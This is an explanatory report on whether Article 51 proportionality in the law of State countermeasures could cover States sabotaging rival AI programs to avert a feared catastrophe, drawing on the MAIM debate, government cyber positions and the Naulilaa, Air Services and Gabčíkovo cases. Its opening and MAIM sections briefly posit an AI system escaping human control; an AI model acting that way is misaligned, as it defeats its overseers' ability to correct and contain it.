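# Proportionality of countermeasures when the injury is a possible future catastrophe

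## What countermeasures are and why the AI race raises the question

A countermeasure is a breach of an international obligation that the law excuses because another State broke the law first. The State taking it does not use force but withholds something it owes, such as market access promised in a trade treaty, until the wrongdoer stops and makes good the damage. International law tolerates this self-help because no authority apart from the UN Security Council enforces the rules. Each State therefore has to respond to violations of its own rights, as Dias (2024) explains in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*. One limit on countermeasures is proportionality, which requires a response to stand in reasonable relation to the injury that provoked it.

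Usually that injury has already happened. But since 2025 some strategists have predicted that States will sabotage one another's AI programs to prevent a catastrophe, either domination by a rival with far superior AI or an AI system that escapes everyone's control. Whether the law of countermeasures could ever cover such sabotage depends partly on what one weighs the sabotage against when the feared injury is in the future and may never happen.

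### The wrong and the excuse

Most of the rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments. Courts still use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and similar bodies referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the Commission's commentary. One of those tribunals, in *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico* (2007), thought that the Articles largely restate customary law (the unwritten rules that States follow out of a sense of legal duty) and partly develop it.

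Countermeasures depend on a prior internationally wrongful act. Article 2 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), as printed by the Centre for International Law, defines this as conduct that is attributable to a State and breaches an international obligation of that State. A failure to act can qualify if the State had a duty to act. Damage is not required unless the particular obligation makes it a condition.

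The Articles set out secondary rules, which govern what follows when a State breaches an obligation. The Commission deliberately kept these separate from what it called primary rules, which define the obligations themselves. A lawyer who wants to call an activity wrongful therefore has to find the broken obligation elsewhere, in a treaty or in custom.

The State that commits the breach is the responsible State, and the State to which it owed the obligation is the injured State. The responsible State must stop the wrongful conduct, if it is still going on, and repair the injury. Countermeasures are a way to pressure it to do both.

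Dias discusses the ransomware attacks that crippled Costa Rica's customs controls, part of its public payroll and the agency that runs its healthcare from April to June 2022. Teachers went unpaid and doctors could not open patients' records. Two criminal groups based in Russia demanded $25 million, which Costa Rica refused to pay. Countermeasures can only be taken against States, so on those facts alone Costa Rica could not use them against the gangs. But if a State was behind the attacks, or had influence over the gangs and failed in a duty to stop them, that State would be responsible and Costa Rica would be the injured State. Costa Rica could then freeze the responsible State's assets, suspend payments owed to it, or try to disable the servers that launched the attack, even where such a step would otherwise be illegal.

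Article 22 removes the wrongfulness of the injured State's breach "if and to the extent" that the breach is a proper countermeasure. In the United Nations volume, the Commission compares this to a shield rather than a sword. The underlying obligation survives, and the injured State must resume performing it once the grounds for the countermeasure are gone.

A countermeasure also protects the injured State only against complaints from the responsible State. Mexico met this limit in *Corn Products v Mexico* (2008), when it defended a tax that broke the North American Free Trade Agreement by arguing that the United States had broken the law first. The tribunal held that foreign investors had rights of their own under the agreement, which a dispute between the two governments could not take away. A State that shut down a rival's datacenter could face the same problem if the outage also breached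 obligations it owed to other States.

A State that relies on the excuse has to prove it, and an honest mistake is no defence. The Commission warns in its commentary on the chapter *Countermeasures* that a State acting on its own assessment of the situation does so at its own risk. If the other side had done nothing unlawful, the supposed countermeasure is itself a breach, and the State that took it is responsible for it.

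Articles 49 to 52 add further conditions. Countermeasures must aim to induce the responsible State to comply with its obligations, not to punish it. The injured State must first call on the other to comply, and must offer to negotiate. As far as possible, it should choose measures it can later undo; the Commission thought irreparable damage could amount to punishment. It may not threaten or use force, or infringe fundamental human rights, humanitarian protections or the inviolability of diplomats. Under Article 51, the response must also be proportionate.

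Some of this is hard to apply to secret operations at machine speed, and lawyers have asked whether the victim of a fast-moving cyberattack must send a demand before it responds. Dias thinks the existing rules are flexible enough to allow rapid and covert responses. However, she is writing about responses to cyber operations that are themselves unlawful, and no one can assume that a rival's AI laboratory is unlawful.

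### What a countermeasure is not

Retorsion is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no legal obligation, such as cutting back diplomatic contacts, stopping voluntary aid, or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. A State may do these things in response to a wrong, or because it dislikes its neighbour's government. Refusing to sell advanced chips to a rival would normally be retorsion, unless a trade agreement between the two States prohibited it. Because retorsion breaches no obligation, it needs no legal justification, and the proportionality test in Article 51 does not apply to it.

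It is not clear that all sabotage is unlawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered cyber operations against Chinese AI development. They found no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as they found none for espionage. An operation might still break a particular rule, for instance by using force or by coercing another State in matters that are its own to decide, but they thought a carefully limited one could avoid both. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union instead regard any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure as a violation, whatever its effects. On that view, practically every act of cyber sabotage needs an excuse, whereas on Corn and Jensen's view some acts need none, and a State could carry those out without having to show that they were proportionate countermeasures.

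Self-defence is a separate excuse. It is available only against an armed attack, and it can justify force, which a countermeasure never can. Self-defence falls under Article 51 of the UN Charter. In this report, "Article 51" always means the proportionality rule for countermeasures in the Articles on State Responsibility. Necessity, under Article 25 of those Articles, is another excuse. A State can plead it even if the other State has done nothing wrong, but only when a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest and there is no other way to protect that interest.

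People often confuse these categories, partly because governments rarely label their actions. Dias notes that few States ever invoke countermeasures by name. A politician who calls an operation "defensive" may mean any of the four, or none, and the conditions for each are quite different.

### The prediction of sabotage

Discussion of the subject spread beyond law journals in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They claim that any great power would act if a rival came close to building it.

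The argument is that other States will see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival and will act before it succeeds. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it may gain weapons and an economy that nobody can resist, and perhaps even the means to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The measures they foresee range from espionage through covert interference with AI development to physical attack on the facilities.

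The actions in that range differ in legal status. A physical attack on a datacenter is a use of force, so it cannot be a countermeasure, and anyone justifying it would have to argue self-defence. Espionage, on Corn and Jensen's account, breaks no general rule. The law of countermeasures matters for covert, non-forcible interference that falls between these two and breaches an obligation.

Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they could not tell whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. The distinction may be a quibble for a strategist, but for a lawyer it decides whether there is anything to discuss, because MAIM needs a legal defence only if it advises States to break the law rather than predicting that they will.

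### The problem of the missing threshold

Of the weaknesses critics found in MAIM, the most relevant to the law is that a state may struggle to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, because most AI progress is harder to recognise than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a rival approaches superintelligence through a series of modest advances and it is unclear which one would justify an attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) at the research organisation RAND, had already responded to the strategy within days of its release. They feared that two powers watching each other's laboratories, each unsure when the critical moment had come, would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

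Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) illustrates the worry with a hypothetical case. American intelligence sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project because of this mistake, and China retaliates. Arnold argues that watching chips and datacenters more closely would not solve the problem, because some of the most important advances are in algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph.

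Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to strike on bad information even without MAIM. They also deny that the threshold is missing, and propose an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. Most projections, they say, put the step from there to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to react. They also argue that a threshold need not be exact to deter. They point out that American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Talks between governments and inspection of datacenters could make the threshold more precise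 over time.

This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, though much of it depends on how fast a recursion would run, which nobody knows. It is far less useful as a legal argument. A State taking countermeasures must first demand that the other side comply with an obligation, and a deliberately blurred line gives the other side nothing definite to comply with. Mutual suspicion does not excuse a mistake either. If Arnold's cloud project breached no obligation, sabotaging it could not be a countermeasure, even if Washington found the chips alarming.

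Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say, in language that sounds legal, that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that threatening sabotage can be "proportionate and justifiable" when a rival is bidding for complete power. They name no legal rule for judging proportionality, and they acknowledge that MAIM is not retaliation. Under it, States disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack.

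Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has since argued that superintelligence will probably arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no country would gain mastery over the rest in a single moment. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs and focus on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to disruption. If Mazarr is right about the pace, States will have less reason to sabotage rival AI programs. But he concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and a government that expects a sudden leap may act on that belief.

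### An injury that nobody has suffered

If such a government wants to stay within the law of countermeasures, its response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", as Article 51 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires. This holds even on the generous assumption that the government can point to some obligation the rival has already broken through its AI program.

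Costa Rica could have met that demand with a list of paralysed ministries, lost export earnings and delayed treatments. A State that sabotages an AI program to prevent a catastrophe has no such list. If it succeeds, there will be no damage from the catastrophe to measure, and nobody will be able to confirm that the danger was real. A lawyer who reads the word "suffered" literally can count only the harm the earlier breach has already done, which may be close to nothing, so even mild sabotage looks excessive. If the lawyer instead counts the feared catastrophe at anything like its full size, almost any non-forcible measure looks proportionate.

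## The parts of the Article 51 test

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account "the gravity of the internationally ...". The test therefore has one comparison, between the response and the injury, and two considerations that can adjust the result. The Commission's commentary, which the United Nations volume reprints, has only seven paragraphs, and three of those mostly recount earlier decisions, so anyone who applies the test to AI sabotage has to rely heavily on a few phrases.

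### Comparing the response with the injury

Article 51 does not specify which feature of a countermeasure to measure. In its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo dispute over a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that "the effects of a countermeasure" must be commensurate with the injury. Proportionality therefore depends on the harm the response does, not the effort it takes or how hostile it looks. Deleting a single file might be a severe countermeasure if the file held the only copy of an AI model that had cost a billion dollars to train.

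Proportionality limits both the kind and the intensity of countermeasure a State may take. But the response need not resemble the wrong. Dias gives the example of economic measures used to answer a breach of an environmental obligation, and a State may also use a cyber operation to answer a wrong committed offline. She adds that a response is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the obligation the other State breached, or a closely related one.

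Suppose a treaty requires two States to register their largest AI training runs and share the results of safety tests, and one State stops complying. The other can easily defend withholding its own results. If it instead disables a datacenter, it has to explain how losing several months' computing compares with losing some test reports.

The Commission says that considering only the "quantitative" element of the injury, which would include money lost or days of disruption, could lead to inequitable results. A State must also weigh "qualitative" factors, such as the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects and the seriousness of the breach. Dias thinks these factors matter especially in cyberspace, where harms such as data breaches are hard to price.

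This is probably the most useful passage in the commentary for a State that fears a catastrophe. If another State broke a rule that exists to prevent mass death, the interest it protects could hardly be more important, even if nobody has died. But the Commission also writes that Article 51 relates proportionality "primarily to the injury suffered". The other factors count only as part of comparing the countermeasure with the injury, and the Commission does not explain how far they can raise the permitted response when the injury is close to zero.

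### Gravity and rights

The gravity of the wrongful act is the seriousness of what the responsible State did. A government that secretly ignores a treaty for years commits a graver wrong than one whose officials file a report late. Gravity in this sense may have little to do with the danger that alarms the other State. Failing to register one training run could be a minor lapse even if the system being trained is very dangerous. The alarmed State would reply that no such lapse is minor, because registration is meant to catch dangerous systems. The Commission's reference to the interest behind the rule gives that reply some support.

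The "rights in question" include those of the wrongdoer. The Commission gives the phrase a "broad meaning" that covers effects on the injured State and on the rights of the responsible State. (Its sentence literally refers to the effect of the *wrongful act* on the responsible State's rights, but it is hard to see what that would mean unless the Commission had the response in mind.) Czechoslovakia's defence in the Gabčíkovo case failed on this ground, because its response had deprived Hungary of its share of a common river. A government whose datacenter is shut down could likewise point to its sovereignty over its territory and infrastructure.

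The Commission adds that the position of other affected States "may also be taken into consideration". This wording is permissive, but it fills a gap in the protection of third States. A countermeasure does not excuse the breach of an obligation owed to a third State, yet much collateral damage breaches no such obligation, and Dias concludes that the injured State is generally not responsible for merely incidental effects on outsiders. If the datacenter also processes payments for banks in a neighbouring country, that country may have no legal claim of its own, but its losses can still count against the operation in the proportionality assessment. Because malicious software can spread well beyond its target, Dias asks for more precaution with cyber countermeasures, including thinking far ahead about what the operation might do.

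### From "not out of proportion" to "commensurate"

An earlier version of the rule gave States more room. The International Law Commission completed its first draft of the Articles in 1996, according to the report on its 2000 session. That draft required that countermeasures "shall not be out of proportion" to the gravity of the wrongful act and its effects on the injured State. The final text of 2001 replaced this negative wording with a positive requirement that countermeasures be commensurate.

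The Commission explained that a negative formulation might allow "too much latitude" when there was already concern about abuse. Under the 1996 wording, a tribunal had to find a response out of proportion before condemning it, so a response of uncertain proportionality had a fair chance of escaping condemnation. Under the 2001 wording, the tribunal has to find that the response was in proportion, and the State relying on the excuse has to prove this. The change may matter little for a blocked shipment with a known price, but it matters a great deal for a catastrophe of unknown probability, because nearly everything about the comparison between injury and response is then doubtful, and the doubt now counts against the State that acted.

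The redraft also changed what States compare the response with. In 1996 they measured it against both the gravity of the wrong and its effects. The 2001 version made the injury the main measure, with gravity also taken into account. A State that could show a grave wrong but little damage therefore had a weaker case for a strong response than before, at least as the text is worded.

It is less clear how much the new wording changes in practice. Dias describes proportionality as "not an exact science" under either wording, and even the stricter one requires only rough equivalence. But tribunals have accepted the new wording. In a 2002 dispute over Korean steel pipe, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said Article 51 sets out "a recognized principle of customary international law", and noted that the United States had also acknowledged a rule of proportionality.

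### Injury or compliance

Governments have disagreed about whether countermeasures should be proportionate to the injury. Countermeasures are meant to make the wrongdoer comply, and a rule of equivalence seems better suited to retaliation. If a wrongdoer can easily absorb a loss equal to the one it caused, a commensurate response will not make it comply. It would seem more logical to judge countermeasures by how much pressure is needed to secure compliance.

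According to Dias, the United States, Ireland and Japan argued along these lines while the Commission was revising its draft. They wanted proportionality to depend partly on the purpose of a countermeasure, so that a response could be more serious than the original breach if nothing milder would make the responsible State stop or repair the wrong. Austria went further in 1992, suggesting that necessity, rather than proportionality, should be the "true criterion" for keeping countermeasures from becoming punitive. Dias finds similar thinking in Denmark's 2023 position on cyber operations and in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 book by a group of experts on how international law applies to such operations. She says the materials the Tallinn experts cited in support suggest "quite the opposite".

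The Commission rejected this approach. It accepted that proportionality is connected to purpose, since a clearly disproportionate measure may reveal an intention to punish. But it said that proportionality also limits measures that do aim at compliance, and that the requirement has "a function partly independent" of whether the measure was needed to achieve it. An injured State therefore has to pass both tests, and a severe measure may be unlawful even if nothing milder would work. In 2009, arbitrators in a WTO dispute over American cotton subsidies similarly noted that the Articles separate the purpose of countermeasures from their permissible level.

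Dias agrees with the Commission. She treats necessity as the question of whether to take countermeasures at all, which turns on whether they can still bring about compliance. It does not determine how far they may go. She argues that if proportionality depended on necessity, both concepts would lose their meaning, States could present excessive or punitive measures as lawful, and disputes would be more likely to escalate.

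Necessity and proportionality are not completely separate in practice. In *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico*, the tribunal held that Mexico's tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued American compliance by other means, without impairing the protection it owed to investors. This is an argument about necessity, but the tribunal used it only to condemn a countermeasure that did more harm than it had to. It did not hold that need could justify a response larger than the injury, and the Commission rejects that position.

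### What governments say about cyber operations

The best evidence of current opinion comes from the papers in which governments explain how international law applies to cyber operations. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work, collects many of them on its page *Countermeasures*. ComplexDiscovery reports that 17 NATO allies had published individual positions by early 2026. Most of them deal with proportionality in a sentence or two, and they do not all measure it the same way.

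| What the response must match | Governments |
|---|---|
| The injury, harm or damage suffered | France (2019), Costa Rica (2023), Czech Republic (2024), Colombia (2025), Thailand (2025) |
| What is needed to secure compliance | United Kingdom (2018), Denmark (2023) |
| Both of these | Italy (2021), United Kingdom (2021) |
| Not specified beyond "necessary and proportionate" or similar words | United States (2016 and 2021), New Zealand (2020), Norway (2021) |

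Recent papers tend to emphasize the injury. *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Thailand, 2025) requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury suffered, then "strictly proportionate", and treats them as a last resort. *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia, 2025) refers to "the damage suffered", which on its face is narrower than injury and would help a State that has suffered nothing yet even less. The Czech Republic's position follows Article 51 closely but mentions only the rights of the injured State. It also states that countermeasures do not require physical damage.

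In 2018 Britain's Attorney General said that countermeasures must be necessary and proportionate to the purpose of inducing compliance. Britain's 2021 statement repeats this but also requires them to be commensurate with the injury suffered. Austria wanted necessity to be the real test in 1992, but its 2024 paper simply cites Article 51. The paper adds that the law of State responsibility cannot justify preventive cyber measures taken before any wrongful act, such as planting a "logic bomb" (hidden code that does damage when triggered) in another State's network.

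Denmark is the most interesting case for future harm. It says in its paper that countermeasures may not go beyond what is necessary to end the illegal conduct, and that States "cannot be presumed to have to suffer actual harm" before taking them. The second remark concerns a cyber operation that the victim's defences have stopped. Measuring proportionality by injury gives almost no guidance in that case, but a State can still ask what would make the attacker stop. The necessity requirement only sets an upper limit, however. Denmark does not say that a response may exceed the injury, and it separately requires countermeasures to be proportionate, so Dias may be reading a little too much into the requirement.

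Because networks are so interconnected, Germany asks States to check especially thoroughly for unwanted side effects. It would let them carry out cyber reconnaissance for that purpose if the reconnaissance itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. A government planning to disable an AI cluster would need reconnaissance of this kind to find out what else runs on the same machines.

These papers are evidence of what governments think the law is, but they are not settled practice. Brazil doubts that some of the Commission's rules on countermeasures are customary law, and recalls the objection that stronger States could abuse them. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, studied the positions of 11 governments on whether uninjured States may take countermeasures, and found wide disagreement and some confusion about the terms. Proportionality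 gets less attention, so there is no reason to expect governments to be more precise about it. The next edition of the Tallinn Manual is also unlikely to provide an authoritative answer. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said it was planned for 2027 and stressed that it will be "academic work, not law".

### Why a State that fears a catastrophe would measure by compliance

In the AI treaty example, the alarmed State has lost some registrations and test results. If it measures its response by that injury, it can do very little. Suppose it instead measures its response by what is needed to make its rival honour the treaty. The rival believes it is months away from a system that will give it a decisive advantage, so suspending a tariff concession will not change its mind. Perhaps only disabling the cluster would. In that case, disabling the cluster becomes proportionate, and the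 alarmed State does not have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is or how many people it might kill.

This is convenient for the alarmed State, but it has the odd consequence that the permitted response grows with the rival's determination rather than with the harm the rival has done. A trivial breach by a stubborn government would justify more damage than a serious breach by a government that gives in easily. Countermeasures could become most severe in an AI race, because each side expects an enormous prize.

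Dias reads "induce" broadly enough to include direct action that stops a breach, such as remotely disabling the computers behind an unlawful cyber operation. She would therefore probably reject the objection that disabling a cluster does not induce anyone to do anything and simply makes the conduct impossible.

The bigger problem is that the rival only has to comply with the obligation it broke. In the example, it can register its training run, hand over the test results and carry on building the system. The alarmed State then has to end its countermeasures, although the danger is as great as before. It wants a binding assurance about the future. The law provides for assurances and guarantees of non-repetition where the circumstances require them, but it is uncertain whether a State may use countermeasures to obtain them. Dias reports the Commission's answer that this depends on whether the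 countermeasures are proportionate to the injury suffered, even though the State's real concern is the future.

### Who judges, and from what standpoint

The injured State makes the first assessment of proportionality, without needing anyone's approval before it acts, and bears the risk of getting it wrong. If its response is excessive, it has committed a wrong of its own, and the target State can consider countermeasures in return. A court or tribunal may later review the matter, but generally only if both States have consented to its jurisdiction. In many disputes, the only other assessment will come from the target State, which is not neutral.

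A tribunal that hears the case decides with hindsight whether there was a wrong at all. On proportionality, however, Dias, following the international lawyer Federica Paddeu, says that a reviewing body should take into account the injured State's circumstances when it acted. Suppose a State disables a rival's cluster in March because its intelligence services believe the system there is about to escape control, and inspectors find in June that the system was weak. That discovery would not by itself make the response disproportionate. But if it also turned out that the rival had broken no obligation, the response would not be a lawful countermeasure.

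The acting State would also need evidence. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the standard of proof is unsettled, though international decisions tend to require "clear and convincing evidence", which in practice means showing that the facts are substantially more likely than not. Intelligence about a secret AI project may fall short of this standard or be too sensitive to produce. Canada and the Czech Republic say that a State need not disclose all its evidence when it takes countermeasures. This protects secrets at the time of the operation, but a State that still withholds its evidence in court will struggle to prove that its response was commensurate with the injury.

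## How three decisions compared the response with the wrong

Few tribunals have had to decide whether a countermeasure was proportionate. The Commission's commentary, in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, relies mainly on three decisions: the Naulilaa award of 1928, about attacks on Portuguese forts in Africa; the Air Services award of 1978, about transatlantic flights; and the 1997 judgment on the Danube dams. None of them involved a feared catastrophe, but with so few precedents, a government that had sabotaged an AI program, or had lost one to sabotage, would have to argue from them.

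### Naulilaa: three deaths and six attacks

In October 1914 Germany was at war and Portugal was still neutral. The governor of German South West Africa, now Namibia, sent an official named Schultze-Jena to the border with Portuguese Angola to arrange food imports and a postal route. He brought about twenty men and an interpreter, Jensen, who barely knew Portuguese. On 19 October he rode to the fort at Naulilaa expecting to meet a senior Portuguese officer, but Jensen had misunderstood the invitation, and the officer was at another post some 50 kilometres away. When Schultze-Jena tried to leave, the Portuguese lieutenant seized his horse's bridle. Every witness except Jensen recalled that Schultze-Jena then aimed his carbine at the lieutenant, who ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two German officers died.

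German forces destroyed the fort at Cuangar on 31 October, attacked four smaller posts in the first half of November, and captured Naulilaa on 18 December. The Portuguese army retreated much further than it had planned, and people across the region rose against colonial rule. Kwanyama forces under King Mandume were the most important of the groups that drove the Portuguese out of southern Angola, according to *Naulila 1914. World War I in Angola and International Law*.

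After the war Portugal claimed compensation under the Treaty of Versailles. Germany replied that the attacks had been lawful reprisals, an older term for countermeasures that also covered armed force. In *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne*, three Swiss arbitrators, de Meuron, Fazy and Guex (1928), rejected this defence because Portugal had committed no wrong. They blamed the deaths on bad interpreting, some imprudence by Schultze-Jena, and a gesture that the lieutenant could reasonably take for a threat. That was enough to decide the point, but the arbitrators added two more grounds and called each decisive. The first was that Germany had never demanded redress from Portugal; its posts had only radioed the news of the "murder" to one another. The second was that the attacks were disproportionate.

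On that last ground, the arbitrators left the general question open, because legal writers had recently begun to disagree about whether reprisals had to be proportionate at all. They held that even if the law did not require a reprisal to match the offence approximately, it must at least prohibit reprisals "out of all proportion" to the act that prompted them. They compared a single incident with three deaths to six attacks that destroyed forts and left many soldiers dead, wounded or captured. They called the disproportion obvious and did not try to measure it.

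The range between an approximate match and gross excess is wide, and the arbitrators did not say where in it a reprisal becomes unlawful. Their comparison was also hypothetical, because they had found no Portuguese wrong. They had to imagine one, and they did not specify how serious it was.

The German international lawyer Bruns criticized the award in a note printed with it in 1929. He thought Portugal had committed an especially serious wrong, because an official mission that crosses a border for agreed talks is entitled to safe conduct. He also argued that a reprisal could not be unlawful until it had forced the wrongdoer to make amends. This is an early version of measuring a response by whether it has secured compliance. It is rather alarming, because it would apparently have allowed Germany to go on destroying forts indefinitely if Portugal had refused to give way.

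A State that fears an AI catastrophe would probably prefer the formula "out of all proportion", since few non-forcible measures would look grossly excessive beside the deaths of millions. But the Commission chose a stricter test in 2001, and the attacks of 1914 would now be unlawful as uses of force, whether or not they were proportionate. The award is more useful to the target State, because if its AI program has broken no obligation, the other State has no wrong to weigh its sabotage against, however frightening the program looked.

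The target could also cite the arbitrators' decision on the uprising, which made Germany pay for part of the damage. Germany could not have foreseen how far the revolt would spread, but it should have expected serious trouble for Portugal after attacking a region Portugal had only recently subdued. The decision concerned compensation, not proportionality, but it would be odd to make a State pay for foreseeable knock-on damage and then ignore that damage when judging whether its response was excessive. If hospitals depend on a datacenter, their losses should therefore be included when comparing the response with the wrong.

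Another episode in the same award is closer to the AI problem, although lawyers seldom mention it in this context. In August 1914 Weck, who commanded a German post in East Africa, heard a false rumour that Portugal had entered the war. He believed that the Portuguese post across the river, at Maziua, was about to attack him, so he decided to attack first. His governor had ordered the border posts to hold back, but Weck's post had no radio, and the telegram with the order arrived too late. His men killed a Portuguese sergeant and a local woman and burned the post.

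Germany apologised and accepted responsibility in principle, so the arbitrators did not have to rule on whether Weck's honest belief excused him. They ordered compensation for the immediate damage. They also thought the mistake at Maziua should have made Germany more restrained after Naulilaa. A tribunal might likewise expect more restraint from a government that had already sabotaged a harmless cloud computing project by mistake.

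### Air Services: adding principle to the scale

The 1978 dispute was much milder. American airlines had the right to fly from the West Coast to Paris via London. In February 1978 Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) told France that it would resume the route in May with six flights a week in each direction, and that passengers would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. France refused because the two countries' 1946 agreement allowed such a "change of gauge" on French and American territory but did not mention third countries. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded its aircraft at Orly airport and sent it back to London with the passengers on board.

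The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day but also prepared to retaliate. On 9 May its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered two French airlines to file their schedules, and on 31 May it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris. The ban was to start on 12 July and last as long as France kept Pan Am off its route. It never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July.

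In the *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the tribunal decided by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the service was continuous. That decision was binding. The tribunal also found unanimously that the United States had the right to retaliate as it did, but this finding was only advisory.

France argued that Air France stood to lose far more than Pan Am. It also objected that the United States was taking away undisputed rights to defend one that France disputed. The United States replied that the two services were roughly equivalent, and that a State could answer the loss of a disputed service by suspending an undisputed one.

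The tribunal began with the rule that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach". It said that in a dispute between States, one must consider the importance of the questions of principle as well as the airlines' losses. France had taken a position of principle by prohibiting changes of gauge in third countries. This mattered to the United States far beyond one route to Paris, because American air transport policy rested on a large number of agreements with other countries. The tribunal therefore concluded that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate".

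The award gives no figures for either airline's losses. Neither government had supplied enough evidence to prove or disprove proportionality, so the tribunal settled for "a very approximative appreciation". This gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. A State that had to prove its response was commensurate under the 2001 text could not count on the same treatment.

Later summaries can make the award look firmer than it is. The Commission writes in the United Nations text that the American measures were "rather more severe" in their economic effect than the French action, although the tribunal had said it could not establish this. The Commission also describes the Los Angeles flights as suspended, but Air France never had to stop them.

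One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, agreed with the answer but had "serious doubts" about proportionality. He accepted that questions of principle count, but wanted the tribunal to consider them "in the light of their probable effects". He also thought that the dispute was wider than the questions the two governments had put to the tribunal, and that proportionality should depend on what the dispute was really about.

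For a State that fears a catastrophe, Air Services is the most helpful of these decisions. Suppose again that a rival has stopped registering its training runs under a treaty. The immediate loss is some paperwork, but the alarmed State can argue that the whole system of AI safety depends on the principle that nobody trains a dangerous model in secret. The comparison with American air policy is quite close if the alarmed State has similar agreements with many other countries, and weaker if it has only this one treaty.

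Reuter's phrase might also help an alarmed State, because a tribunal could use it to consider what would probably follow if the rival's position prevailed. But the State would have to say how probable the catastrophe was, since the phrase concerns probable effects rather than the worst possible ones. It could avoid doing so by arguing only from principle.

The target State would point to how mild the American response was. It concerned the same agreement and kind of service, and the Commission cites the case in *Countermeasures* as its example of a response closely related to the broken obligation. Washington acted publicly, gave Air France six weeks' notice of the ban, and had already offered arbitration. The tribunal wanted States to use countermeasures with great moderation, as "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of their opponent. Covert sabotage gives the opponent no chance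 to respond wisely. The tribunal was particularly worried about air services because disturbing such a sensitive network can have wide and unforeseeable consequences, and one could say the same about the networks that connect large datacenters.

### The Danube: a serious breach and an excessive answer

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended work in 1989 and then abandoned it. It pleaded ecological necessity, but the plea later failed. To use what it had already built, Czechoslovakia turned in November 1991 to a substitute called Variant C, which needed a dam only on its own territory. Hungary gave notice in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty. That October, Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted most of its water into its own canal.

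Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia broke up. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), it argued that Variant C was not a breach because it was the closest available way of carrying out the treaty. Slovakia raised countermeasures only as an alternative argument, but the judges considered that argument anyway.

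The Court agreed that Hungary had committed an earlier wrong by breaking the treaty, but held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate response. In paragraphs 85 to 87 it relied on a 1929 judgment about the River Oder, which had recognised that all the States along a navigable river have equal rights in its use. The Court said that modern law had strengthened this principle for uses other than navigation. By "unilaterally assuming control of a shared resource", Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its equitable and reasonable share of the Danube. The Court also mentioned the diversion's continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, on the Hungarian side of the river. Hungary had consented to a diversion as part of the joint project, but that did not authorise Czechoslovakia to divert the water on its own.

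The Court wrote little in these paragraphs about the injury to Czechoslovakia. It did not estimate the value of the abandoned works or explain how much water Czechoslovakia could lawfully have taken. A smaller diversion might have been proportionate, or perhaps any unilateral control over the river would have failed the test. The judgment can support both readings, although the second makes it hard to see why the Court discussed proportionality instead of declaring the measure forbidden.

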